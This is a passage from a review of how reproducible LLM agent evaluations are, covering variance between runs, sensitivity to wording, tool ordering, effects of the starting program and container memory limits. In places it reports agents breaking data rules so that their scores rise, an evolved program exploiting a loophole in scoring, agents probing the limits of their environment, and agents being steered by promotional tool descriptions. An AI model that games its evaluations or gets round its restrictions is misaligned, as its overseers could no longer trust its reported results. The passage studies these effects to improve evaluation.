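Setting the temperature to 0 made the runs diverge later but did not visibly reduce the spread of their scores. Across the six comparisons in the table, the standard deviation rose in four and stayed the same in two. The increases could be due to chance. With ten runs per setting, even the largest relative increase, from 0.7 to 1.2 points, is too small to pass a standard test for a difference in variance.

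One likely reason is that the delay is so short. If rounding makes two runs differ at token 56 and the attempt continues for thousands of tokens, almost all of the attempt can still vary.

Lowering the temperature to 0 had a much larger effect on DeepSWE-preview's average score, which fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% in R2E-Gym. A user who chose temperature 0 to get reproducible results would have lost more than a third of the solved tasks without making the results any more reproducible. Devstral-2's averages hardly changed.

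Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. However, they lowered its temperature from 1.0 to 0, and Devstral-2's only from 0.2 to 0. Without intermediate settings, it is hard to tell how much of the difference in results comes from the models and how much from the size of the temperature change.

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, used four temperatures from 0 to 1. Their models wrote code for a data analysis without a loop in which to revise it, so the experiment tests code generation and not agents. The task was to process records of government appointments in a Canadian province, work out how often people were reappointed, and fit a regression line. Six models, four temperatures and two ways of prompting made 48 configurations, and ten attempts at each gave 480 analyses. (One model, GPT-5-mini, accepts only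 its default temperature, so its four settings were really one.)

Identical configurations produced different regression results even at temperature 0. Across the whole experiment, the estimated slopes varied in size and sign. Most analyses found no statistically significant relationship, as a human analyst did, but a few would have led a reader to conclude the opposite.

The estimates fell into clusters, which suggests that a few separate decisions caused much of the variation. The models differed in how they sorted the records, how they treated missing values and which records they kept. The prompts didn't specify how to make these decisions, and human analysts also disagree when the choice is left to them. Cui and Alexander cite an earlier project in which 29 research teams analysed the same data on football referees. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.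 Some run-to-run variation therefore occurs because the task has more than one defensible solution, and lowering the temperature can't remove that ambiguity.

### One task, 52 times

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, but a company often cares about one task of its own. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied one such task. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each finished program by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the original program scored 0.7148 on a million flights that the agents never saw.

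Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested three coding agents, pi, OpenCode and Hermes, with each of two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash. Each of the six pairings attempted the task 52 times. After excluding runs that broke the rules on the use of data, they found that the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 in average AUC. This was smaller than the typical standard deviation between identical runs, which was 0.0107.

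Retraining and rescoring the same finished program changed the AUC by only about 0.0002, and the sampling error from the choice of test flights was about 0.0005, so nearly all the variation came from what the agents did during the attempt. Runs that used more computing time tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 within pairings. This doesn't show that allowing more computing time would raise scores, because an agent may continue for longer when its search is going well.

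Another 156 runs used the same agents with GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash. The next table compares several differences with the run-to-run standard deviation for GLM-5.3 Flash, which is 0.0104.

| Comparison | Difference in AUC | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' programs and the original program | 0.0277 | 2.7 |
| Larger and smaller model | 0.0091 | 0.9 |
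| Best and worst agent with the larger model | 0.0067 | 0.6 |
| Best and worst agent with the smaller model | 0.0039 | 0.4 |

A few runs are enough to see that the agents improve the program, but not to rank the agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, and the weaker pairing had the better average in 28% to 44% of all possible draws. The larger model was clearly better on average, but the smaller one still did better in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

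Repetition also exposed rare violations of the data rules, which occurred in ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment. In five, the agents trained on labelled data they were allowed to use only for evaluation, and in the other five they calculated features from the batch of flights they were supposed to predict. The seven highest-scoring runs in the experiment were all among these ten, and excluding the ten lowers the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Repeating a task and keeping the top result without checking it may therefore favour runs that break the rules.

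With the rule-breaking runs excluded, keeping the best of three attempts raised the median AUC by 0.0081, close to the gain from using the larger model. Repetition helped mostly by avoiding bad results. Going from one attempt to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 but the 95th by only 0.0076.

Some of these gains did not carry over to flights from another year. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, the same year as the test flights. On flights from 2007, the average improvement over the original program was only a third as large, and the standard deviation between runs fell to 0.0060. Within a pairing, the rank correlation between runs' scores in the two years was only 0.38, so part of what made a run score well in 2006 was specific to that year.

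The experiment covers a single task, so its numbers may not apply elsewhere. Still, 52 runs of each pairing were enough to reveal a ranking problem that the usual one to three runs would have missed.

### Larger swings in long office tasks

*SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the same agent almost completed a task in one run and achieved almost nothing in another. The benchmark tests whether agents can operate real business software, such as accounting and customer databases, through a web browser, and it gives partial credit through weighted checkpoints. In three attempts to handle an employee's grievance across several applications, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1. In the best run, it completed the personnel records, the expenses and the follow-up tasks.

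On a second task, an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 in three runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro had the most consistent scores and the lowest average, with 0.10 in every run.

Partial credit can vary this much because later steps depend on earlier ones. In another task, Claude Opus 4.6 entered a client as a person instead of a company. The checkpoint for the client record was worth one point, but the invoices, payment and balance all depended on that record, so the model lost 10 of the 33 available points.

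Shi and colleagues restored the software to the same initial state before every run. They attribute the variation to random choices by the model at critical points. Resetting the software rules out leftover data as a cause, but it doesn't control how fast pages load or when background processing finishes, so some of the variation may have come from the environment. The two tasks are case studies, and their results probably vary more than most. Across the whole benchmark, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt, averaged over the four models that the researchers ran repeatedly.

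### When success depends on one idea

Results on research tasks can also vary because only some attempts find the decisive idea. In *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to improve on the best published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. Each run had eight high-end GPUs and 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 made four independent attempts at each of six benchmarks. The table shows the percentage improvement over the published model in each attempt.

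| Benchmark | Subject | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT | Astronomical events | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| DART-Eval | Genomics | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| TIDMAD | Dark-matter signals | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| CheMixHub | Chemical mixtures | 11.9 | 12.4 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Mars-Bench | Images of Mars | 46.4 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 44.3 |
| PFDelta | Electricity grids | 64.4 | 65.3 | 32.5 | 29.4 |

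Results were stable on five benchmarks, where the agent found similar improvements in each run. These gains came mostly from standard engineering, such as replacing part of the model with a stronger one. The large gain on Mars-Bench was as repeatable as the small ones.

PFDelta was the exception. In two of the four runs, the agent thought of a less obvious way to reformulate the model's training objective, and the error fell by about 65%. In the other two it didn't, and the error fell by about 30%. The average reduction was 47.9%, but no single run came close to that.

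Zhong and colleagues conclude that gains from an insight vary more than gains from routine engineering. This is plausible because a run either finds the idea or doesn't, but the evidence comes from only one benchmark. Two successes in four attempts are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

Attempts in the same experiments also varied in whether they produced a model that could be tested, which the final scores don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro often finished without saving a testable model, and the researchers then reran the whole attempt. It saved one on the first attempt for 13 of the 20 benchmarks, but needed five attempts for TIDMAD. Its published average gain of 6.8% therefore covers only attempts that produced a testable model, and a user with time for only one attempt should expect less.

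### A benchmark with little variation

Results were much steadier on *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark from Apple. Its 258 tasks require an agent to read images that a simulated user sends during a conversation and act on them, choosing from more than 500 software tools. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that the success rate had a standard deviation below 1.3% across repeated complete runs, even though the simulated user is also a language model and could add variation.

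If the 1.3% is in percentage points, the earlier formula gives at most a 9% chance (2 × 258 × 0.013²) that two attempts at the same task disagree, compared with 22.5% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym. The types of failure may help explain the lower rate. For capable models, 53% of failures came from misreading an image in an otherwise correct sequence of steps, and a model that misreads a label once may well misread it every time.

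The ranking of the models stayed essentially the same when Ma and colleagues had other language models judge the results, and it did not change when they excluded conversations in which the simulated user had behaved incorrectly. Those checks concern the scoring, but the standard deviation also supports the broad ranking, because it is small compared with the range of success rates, from 11.6% to 48.8%.

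Noise is more likely to change the order of models whose scores are close. Claude 4.5 Opus led with 48.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed with 48.1%. If those are the true averages and both models have a standard deviation of 1.3 points, Gemini would score higher in about one in three comparisons of single runs.

### What repetition can and cannot show

Repeating a run with the same configuration shows how much the results vary by chance, which researchers can use to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. Averaging more runs also gives a more precise estimate. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, so ten runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points give a standard error of about half a point.

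That precision applies only to the configuration the researchers ran. Devstral-2 averaged 34.9% over ten runs in R2E-Gym, and those runs could not have shown that the same model averages 63.5% in nano-agent.

A result can be the same in every repeat and still depend on one choice in the setup. When Cui and Alexander split their data analysis into a series of prompts, all 40 attempts by Gemini Flash 3 failed at the second step because the code handled a file path incorrectly. When they put the whole task into one prompt, all 40 attempts ran to completion. Someone who had repeated only the first version might have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

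Random token choice, rounding on the server and timing in the environment all contribute to the standard deviation across repeated runs, so repetition alone can't separate their effects. To do that, an experimenter has to hold one cause fixed, as Patodiya did by switching off the server's cache.

With hosted models, it is also hard to be sure that nothing has changed between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka fixed the versions of their agents and the names of their models, but the hosting companies can change the software behind a name at any time. The runs with the larger and smaller GLM models took place on consecutive days, so a change on the server could have contributed to the difference of 0.0091. This is unlikely, because an earlier, smaller comparison, in which the two models' runs overlapped in time, gave a similar difference of 0.0075. Alternating between the two models throughout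 the experiment would have spread the effect of any such change over both.

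## Experiments that change only the wording or format

Researchers found large formatting effects in language models before agents were common. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples followed by a question. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Formatting still affected accuracy in larger models, with more examples, and after training to follow instructions. A format that worked well for one model often did not for another, so a benchmark that uses a single format may favour some models by accident.

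### Tests with a single answer

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates the worked examples in the prompt. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from history to mathematics.

| Model | Gap between best and worst separator, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 |
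| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 |

Any of the three smaller models could rank first on MMLU, depending on which separator the researchers chose. MMLU has thousands of questions, so the gaps are too large to be due to chance, and the separator doesn't change the content of a question.

However, most separators lowered GPT-4o's score far less than the worst one did. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with the best separator, "@", and 33.0% with the worst, "?", but it averaged 69.3% over all 30, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance.

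Some of the measured sensitivity comes from the scoring. Many benchmarks take the model's answer from the probabilities of the letters A to D at the first token, even if the model would have started with something else. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) compares this method with reading the letter after an explicit "ANSWER:" line, measuring how much the accuracy gap between two models varied across five wordings. On questions about networks, the gap varied by a median of 25 points with first-token scoring and 5 points with the answer line. On questions about molecules and music, the scoring method made almost no difference. The paper also cites *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), which attributes much of the reported sensitivity to rigid rules for extracting answers and reports that rankings agreed better across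 prompts when a language model judged the answers.

A stable average can also hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each question from a difficult science test 100 times per prompt. Some prompts began with "Please answer the following question" and others with "I order you to answer the following question". On individual questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed by up to 60 percentage points between these two wordings. With 100 attempts per prompt, a 60-point difference is more than eight times its standard error. The polite wording did better on some questions and worse on others, and these differences cancelled out over the whole test.

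### Rewording an agent's task

An agent that misreads its instructions can carry the mistake into every later action (*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, 2026). Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Their robustness score is the accuracy on these versions divided by the accuracy on the original, capped at 1.

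The scores varied widely between models, and the newest models generally did modestly better. Changes to date formats, field names and the layout of tool results had little effect on most models. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical faults but remain vulnerable to rephrasing.

But the rephrasing did not always preserve the task. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version mentions France and asks about Paris, which gives the agent the answers to two steps. In an example of a stronger rewriting style, a traveller who "would like to depart after 11 AM" now wants "nothing before 11 AM", which turns a preference into a condition. The researchers told GPT-4o to keep all the information, but the filter they describe removed only stray formatting and very short outputs.

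Capping the score at 1 also makes models look more sensitive to rewording than they are, because it removes chance gains but keeps chance losses. If rewording has no effect and the ratio varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score is about 0.96. Scores slightly below 1 are therefore weak evidence of sensitivity, especially with only 26 tasks.

### Whether the model uses its tools

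Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that wording can affect whether models call their tools. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions about molecules in five wordings, along with programs that could answer every question. The programs returned the same answers under every wording, but the models did not always call them.

Qwen3-8B was asked to count the non-hydrogen atoms in a molecule, with the question worded five ways. Under four wordings, it called a program to count them and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms itself and got the answer wrong. When the prompt included the program's result, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

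If a model calls a tool in a share c of its attempts, and its accuracy is a₁ with a call and a₀ without one, then

accuracy = a₀ + c × (a₁ − a₀)

For example, with a₁ = 0.98 and a₀ = 0.5, a wording that lowers c from 0.95 to 0.55 lowers accuracy from about 96% to 76%. In the molecule experiment, a₁ was between 0.97 and 1, so accuracy depended mainly on how often a model called the tool. The next table shows how much that frequency varied across the five wordings, in percentage points.

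| Setup | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool description | 43 | 27 | 22 |
| Answer-format instruction removed | 35 | 21 | 8 |
| Second tool description | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Third tool description | 34 | 30 | 11 |

When models used tools, changing the wording shifted the accuracy gap between two models by a median of 17 points, compared with 2 points when the prompt already contained the program's result. In 4 of 15 model pairs, changing the wording reversed which model was more accurate. Repeating the experiment unchanged moved these figures by at most about 2 points, so run-to-run variation can't explain the effect.

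However, the wordings were not fully equivalent, because they gave different instructions about the answer format, and one asked for the answer alone. Under that wording, the older model Qwen2.5-72B called a tool in at most 3% of attempts, compared with at least 61% under the others. It may have followed the instruction literally and skipped the tool call. Messing's rule requires variants to have the same answer format, so this prompt is not a variant of the others. Removing the format instruction made Qwen2.5-72B call its tools under every wording and made Llama-3.1-8B much steadier, but Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 remained sensitive to the rest of the wording.

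### Descriptions and order of tools

Agents often choose between several tools that could do the same job. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tool listings, and required them to call one tool. When the listings were identical, both models picked the first one in about 86% of trials, about 72 percentage points more often than the second.

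The order of identical listings carries no information about which tool is better, so the effect of order comes purely from presentation. Its direction depends on the model. In an exploratory experiment with two neutral descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first tool only 21% of the time. The effect disappeared for GPT-5.4-nano when a restriction on region or language ruled out one of the tools.

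Wang then added praise to one listing, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool". Four kinds of praise together raised a tool's share of picks by about 43 percentage points. A single superlative did about as well as a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. A script confirmed that the praise phrases contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities. Praise still carries some meaning, since a person might also treat a recommendation as weak evidence of quality. Wang calls the results provisional because independent ratings of the phrases are not yet complete.

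Praise did more harm when the praised tool could not do the job. On tasks with a numerical limit, GPT-5.4-nano picked a tool whose limit was too low in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. When asked to handle a 300 MB file, it chose a tool limited to 5 MB in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. Wang separated out the tasks with numerical limits only after seeing the data, so another experiment is needed to confirm this result.

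Other edits may have even larger effects. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites earlier work in which changing a tool's description increased its use more than tenfold.

### Rewriting code without changing what it does

A coding agent reads much more code than instructions, so the style of the code may matter too. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the repositories for 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a related benchmark with longer tasks. The 14 kinds of change included swapping the two branches of an if/else statement, renaming a variable and adding code that never runs. Each variant combined three kinds at randomly chosen places.

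The researchers ran Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 in each of two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, on two benchmarks, for a total of 16 configurations. For each task, the agent made 20 attempts on the original code and one on each of 20 variants. This design separates the effect of the rewriting from run-to-run variation. Running each variant once also gives a more precise average than running fewer variants repeatedly, because each attempt samples a new variant.

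Success rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations. Six of these losses were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The largest average loss was 6.7 points. The table shows averages over the four models.

| Benchmark | Harness | Solved on original code | Loss after rewriting, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.1% | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.2% | 1.9 |
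| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.4% | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.3% | 3.7 |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, is consistently more robust than OpenCode. The evidence is stronger on SWE-bench Pro, where OpenCode has the larger average loss no matter which model is excluded. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenCode's average loss is larger only because of Qwen, which lost 5.5 points in OpenCode and 0.2 in mini-SWE-agent. Without Qwen, mini-SWE-agent has the larger average loss. The largest single loss, 6.7 points for Opus on SWE-bench Pro, also occurred in mini-SWE-agent.

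Three tasks account for about two thirds of that 6.7-point loss. Across the experiment, one task's success rate fell by 50 points in one configuration, and another's rose by 55. But only 14 of 432 single-task comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone could produce that many, so the averages are better evidence than the result for any one task.

The researchers checked whether the changes preserved the code's behaviour by applying each kind of change throughout three projects and running nearly 43,000 tests. No test result changed. They did not test every variant separately, and tests can miss differences, but the code probably behaved the same in almost all cases.

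The rewritten code was harder to read. Some of the added code contained words from the bug report, so searching for those words returned false leads, which Opus followed in one failed attempt. A human programmer might have done the same, so part of the loss reflects deliberate obstacles rather than a change of style. In another attempt, MiniMax found the rewriting in the version history and undid it.

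Rewriting also raised the cost of successful attempts on SWE-bench Verified in all eight configurations, by 4.0% to 22.9%. An agent can therefore be sensitive to the style of the code even when its success rate stays the same.

*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) proposes using this sensitivity as a defence. Its agents rewrote programs with patterns taken from real repositories, which made the programs harder for other agents to analyse for security flaws. Here too, the evidence that the programs still worked comes from tests.

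### Wording in alignment evaluations

Alignment evaluations test for unwanted behaviour, such as dishonesty, flattery or attempts to get around restrictions. If an evaluation uses only one wording, researchers may mistake a reaction to that wording for a general tendency of the model.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents prompts such as "Do what you want" and access to a folder of files. One behavior they counted was boundary probing, in which an agent tests or reasons about the limits of its environment. Most of it was harmless reasoning about blocked software.

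An 80-run pilot tested two rewordings of each of two prompts on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One prompt, "Do what you want.", became "Do whatever you would like to do." or "It is entirely up to you what you do." The main behaviours persisted under every rewording, with the agents still spending most of their time exploring and using all their allowed turns. But one model's boundary probing fell from 2.7–3.7 turns per run to 0.0–0.1.

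In a second pilot, where the folder contained city budget records, rewording "Do what you want." had the opposite effect, raising Llama's boundary probing from 0.13 turns per run to between 0.6 and 1.0. With a set of education records, 60% of Qwen's runs with the original prompt included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with none for one rewording and all for the other.

The sentences are close in meaning, but with only ten runs for each combination of model and rewording, the effect of wording is hard to separate from run-to-run variation. For example, the share of runs in which Llama wrote a file or set itself a task rose from 53% with the original prompt to between 80% and 100% with the reworded ones. When Kozachek and Srivastava later repeated the original prompt, the share was 100%, an increase at least as large as under any rewording. They did not report a similar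 repeat for the large drop in boundary probing, so its cause is less certain.

This uncertainty affects one of Kozachek and Srivastava's main results, that boundary probing was 60% lower in folders with realistic records than in an almost empty one. They say this figure applies only to the exact prompts they used.

*PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models bring up stored memories where they don't belong, found smaller changes. On 50 reworded samples, the failure rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. In a related test of flattery, GPT-5.2 stayed at 52%. *PersistBench* concludes that its results don't depend on particular phrases. But if the two sets of answers are independent, the 8-point change for Gemini has a standard error of about 9 points, so the test can rule out very large effects of wording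 but not moderate ones.

When rewording a prompt raises some models' scores and lowers others', the average change can be close to zero even if every model is sensitive to wording. A more informative measure is the size of each model's change, in either direction, compared with the change from running the original prompt again.

### Are newer models less sensitive?

Some evidence suggests that newer models are less sensitive to wording, but the improvement is uneven. Rabanser and colleagues provide the clearest support, and the newest models they tested included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Even in their results the gains were modest, and the changes in meaning and the capped score make them hard to measure precisely.

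Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. In the separator experiment, the gap on a test of common sense was 40 points for Llama-3.1-70B and 29.1 for the 8B version. In the molecule experiment, the Qwen3 models with 14 billion parameters or more called their tools under almost every wording, while the 4B and 8B models did not. But Qwen2.5-72B, from the previous generation, varied most. This suggests that training also matters, although the models differ in design too.

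The 76 points reported in 2023 are a maximum difference between formats, while the 6.7 points in the code experiment are an average loss over many tasks after random changes, so the drop from one to the other does not measure progress. The code experiment also recorded swings of 50 points or more on single tasks.

Capable recent models can still be sensitive to wording or format in particular situations. Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest loss in the code experiment when it ran in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, but in OpenCode it had the smallest loss of the four models on the same benchmark. When two tools had equivalent descriptions, all the models that Wang tested for order effects, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, strongly preferred one position.

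## Experiments that change the starting point or the computing environment

Every agent has a starting point, such as a position in a search or an existing program, and runs on a machine with limited resources. Changing either can change the result even if the task's wording stays the same.

### Sixteen agents and one first move

In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of 16 agents searched a grid of 101 by 101 cells, each hiding a payoff between 0 and 100. In each of 15 rounds, every agent picked a cell, received its payoff, and could then see the choices and payoffs of three neighbours in a fixed network. All agents used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The main measure was the average payoff over all agents and rounds.

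The standard prompt explained the game and the network but gave no advice about the first round. In 480 games, 7,677 of the agents' 7,680 first moves were to the exact centre of the grid. The researchers then repeated the games on the same grids, adding one sentence to the first-round prompt that told the agents to pick their first cell at random. The average payoff rose by 9.44 points.

The centre is a sensible starting cell for a lone agent because, if the best cell could be anywhere, no other cell is closer to it on average. But 16 agents that all start there learn the payoff of only one cell. If a share q of the cells have payoffs of at least 80, the chance that n random picks include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, the same formula used earlier for diverging runs.

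The grids came in three levels of difficulty, which differed in their share of high-reward cells. The table shows the formula's result for each level, assuming the centre is a typical cell.

| Difficulty | Everyone on one cell | One agent and three neighbours, random cells | All 16 agents, random cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 59% | 97% |
| Moderate | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| High | 5% | 19% | 56% |

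Agents with identical starts also gain nothing from the network at first, because their neighbours' reports contain nothing new. They then choose their second move from almost the same information and spend several of the 15 rounds spreading out.

Groups given the standard prompt did not catch up later. They found a cell worth at least 99 in 25% to 54% of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 62% to 76% for groups with random starts. Even in the last round, their average payoff was 6.53 points lower. Agents in both versions often copied their neighbours and ended up only two or three cells apart, so a group that settled on a mediocre peak had little chance of leaving it.

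The gain is far larger than chance would explain. The test statistic that He and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.6 points, but that treats all 480 pairs of games as independent, although each of the 60 grids appeared in eight pairs. Treating only the grids as independent would raise the standard error to at most 1.7 points, and the gain is more than five times that.

Changing the shape of the network made much less difference, and results varied by less than 3 points across eight shapes. However, every agent had three neighbours in all eight, so more varied networks might have had a larger effect.

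Both versions of the experiment used the same grids and scoring, so the extra sentence did not make the task easier. It supplied strategy, so it was a design change rather than a rewording. The experiment used only one model and one prompt template, and other models may not share the preference for the centre.

### Starting programs in evolutionary search

Evolutionary program search repeatedly uses a language model to modify a program, scores each new version, and builds further changes on the best ones. OpenEvolve is an open-source system that does this. Its users have to supply the first program, and one might expect a better first program to give a better result.

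Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared OpenEvolve with their own system, Engram, in *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*. In Engram, an agent plans and runs experiments, records what it learned in a shared file, and hands over to a new agent with an empty context.

One of their tasks applies prefix caching, described earlier, to tables that a language model processes row by row. The systems had to write a program that reorders the rows, and the values within each row, so that consecutive rows begin with as much identical text as possible. Text reuse counts for 95% of the score and speed for 5%.

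The simple starting program sorted the columns by their number of distinct values and the rows alphabetically. The strong starting program was Greedy Group Recursion (GGR), the best published human design. For GGR, the researchers also tried a prompt from an earlier benchmark. They ran each method ten times, with 100 program evaluations per run. The table shows the average of the best scores.

| Starting program | Prompt | OpenEvolve | Engram |
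|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | General | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| GGR | General | 0.689 | 0.724 |
| GGR | Centred on GGR | 0.712 | 0.732 |

Starting from the stronger program lowered OpenEvolve's average by 0.025 and left Engram's almost unchanged. Changing only the prompt then brought OpenEvolve's average back to 0.712, close to its result from the simple start.

The drop may have occurred because the best solutions are hard to reach from GGR. The best programs developed from the simple start did not use GGR's recursive structure. A search that begins with GGR may have to go through worse programs to reach such solutions, and selection by score tends to discard those programs. Engram can keep developing an approach after it makes results worse. On another task, sending data cheaply between cloud regions, one agent's new approach raised the cost from $772 to $1,104, and a later agent developed the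 same approach into a solution that cost $644.

It is less clear that these differences exceed run-to-run variation, because Karimi and colleagues give no standard deviations for them. With ten runs per average, OpenEvolve's change of 0.023 between prompts would be statistically significant by a standard test only if the standard deviation between runs were below about 0.024. The margin of error they report for OpenEvolve on a transaction-scheduling task implies a standard deviation of about 4% of the average. At the same percentage, the standard deviation here would be 0.028, which is slightly too large for the change to be significant.

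Engram's lead of 0.035 from the GGR start with the general prompt is more likely to be real. The claim that OpenEvolve is more sensitive to the prompt than Engram has weaker support, because it rests on the difference between two changes, 0.023 and 0.008, each with its own error. The standard deviation would have to be below about 0.012 to confirm it. The second prompt also gave more explicit guidance on the recursive structure and the objective, so the prompts differed in content as well as wording.

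An earlier experiment on the same table-ordering problem had the opposite result. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), OpenEvolve stagnated when it started from a very simple program that did not reorder columns. When it started from GGR, it produced a program that reused about as much text as GGR and ran three times faster. The search that stagnated never reached the idea of giving each row its own column order. The general prompt used by Karimi and colleagues explains this idea with a worked example, which may be why their simple start did so well.

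A strong start was not always better in *Let the Barbarians In* either. On a cloud-scheduling task, a simple greedy program led to better results than a stronger published policy. On the table-ordering task, OpenEvolve never scored above 0.74 when all its separate populations started from GGR, but reached 0.7755 when they started from different programs. (The speed part of the score was calculated differently, so these numbers aren't comparable with those in the table.)

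Other experiments suggest that such searches tend to stay near their starting point. In *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026), different example programs led the model to explore different kinds of solution. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) recommends starting with a program whose structure is already promising, although its largest experiment was run only once.

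The length of the first program seems to matter less than its structure. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) followed 150 chains of 300 successive changes, starting from programs of three sizes. A larger starting program led to slightly more variety, but the results for different sizes overlapped substantially. The median chain visited only about ten distinct program structures.

Researchers usually run each evolutionary search method only once, according to *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). Oved, Pony and colleagues ran three methods 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 steps per run. On the task of sending data between clouds, EvoX had the lowest expected score from one run but the highest from the best of 40. The best of 40 is a single program, so one lucky run can decide that ranking.

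One of the highest scores, on transaction scheduling, was false. The best program from a method called AdaEvolve scored about four times as high as any earlier result because it scheduled one transaction and ignored the other 99. This loophole appeared in two of the 40 runs, so a single run would probably not have revealed it.

### Memory limits and spurious crashes

Anthropic's engineers began to study computing resources when their scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 tasks that agents solve by running commands on a computer, each with a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its allocation, while the leaderboard's provider let containers exceed theirs briefly. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's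 ability.

The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings. The strictest, called 1×, enforced the recommended amounts exactly, and the most generous had no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than at 1× (p < 0.01).

| Change of setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| From 1× to 3× | 5.8% to 2.1% | Up about 2 points, within noise (p = 0.40) |
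| From 3× to no cap | 2.1% to 0.5% | Up almost 4 points |

Increasing resources up to 3× mainly prevented crashes. This had little effect on the score because most of the attempts that crashed at 1× were not on course to succeed.

*AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why a strict limit causes so many crashes. It measured Claude Code's memory use on software repair tasks with no limits in place. The agent program needed a steady 185 MB or so, but the commands it ran, especially tests, caused bursts that lasted one or two seconds. In the most extreme case, memory use averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB. A limit set anywhere near the average would have ended that attempt.

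Memory use peaked about 65% of the way through an attempt on average, so a crash at that point destroys most of the work. These crashes are also hard to predict. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, the agent took 402, 222 and 259 seconds and produced three different solutions, so the same memory limit could stop one attempt but not the next.

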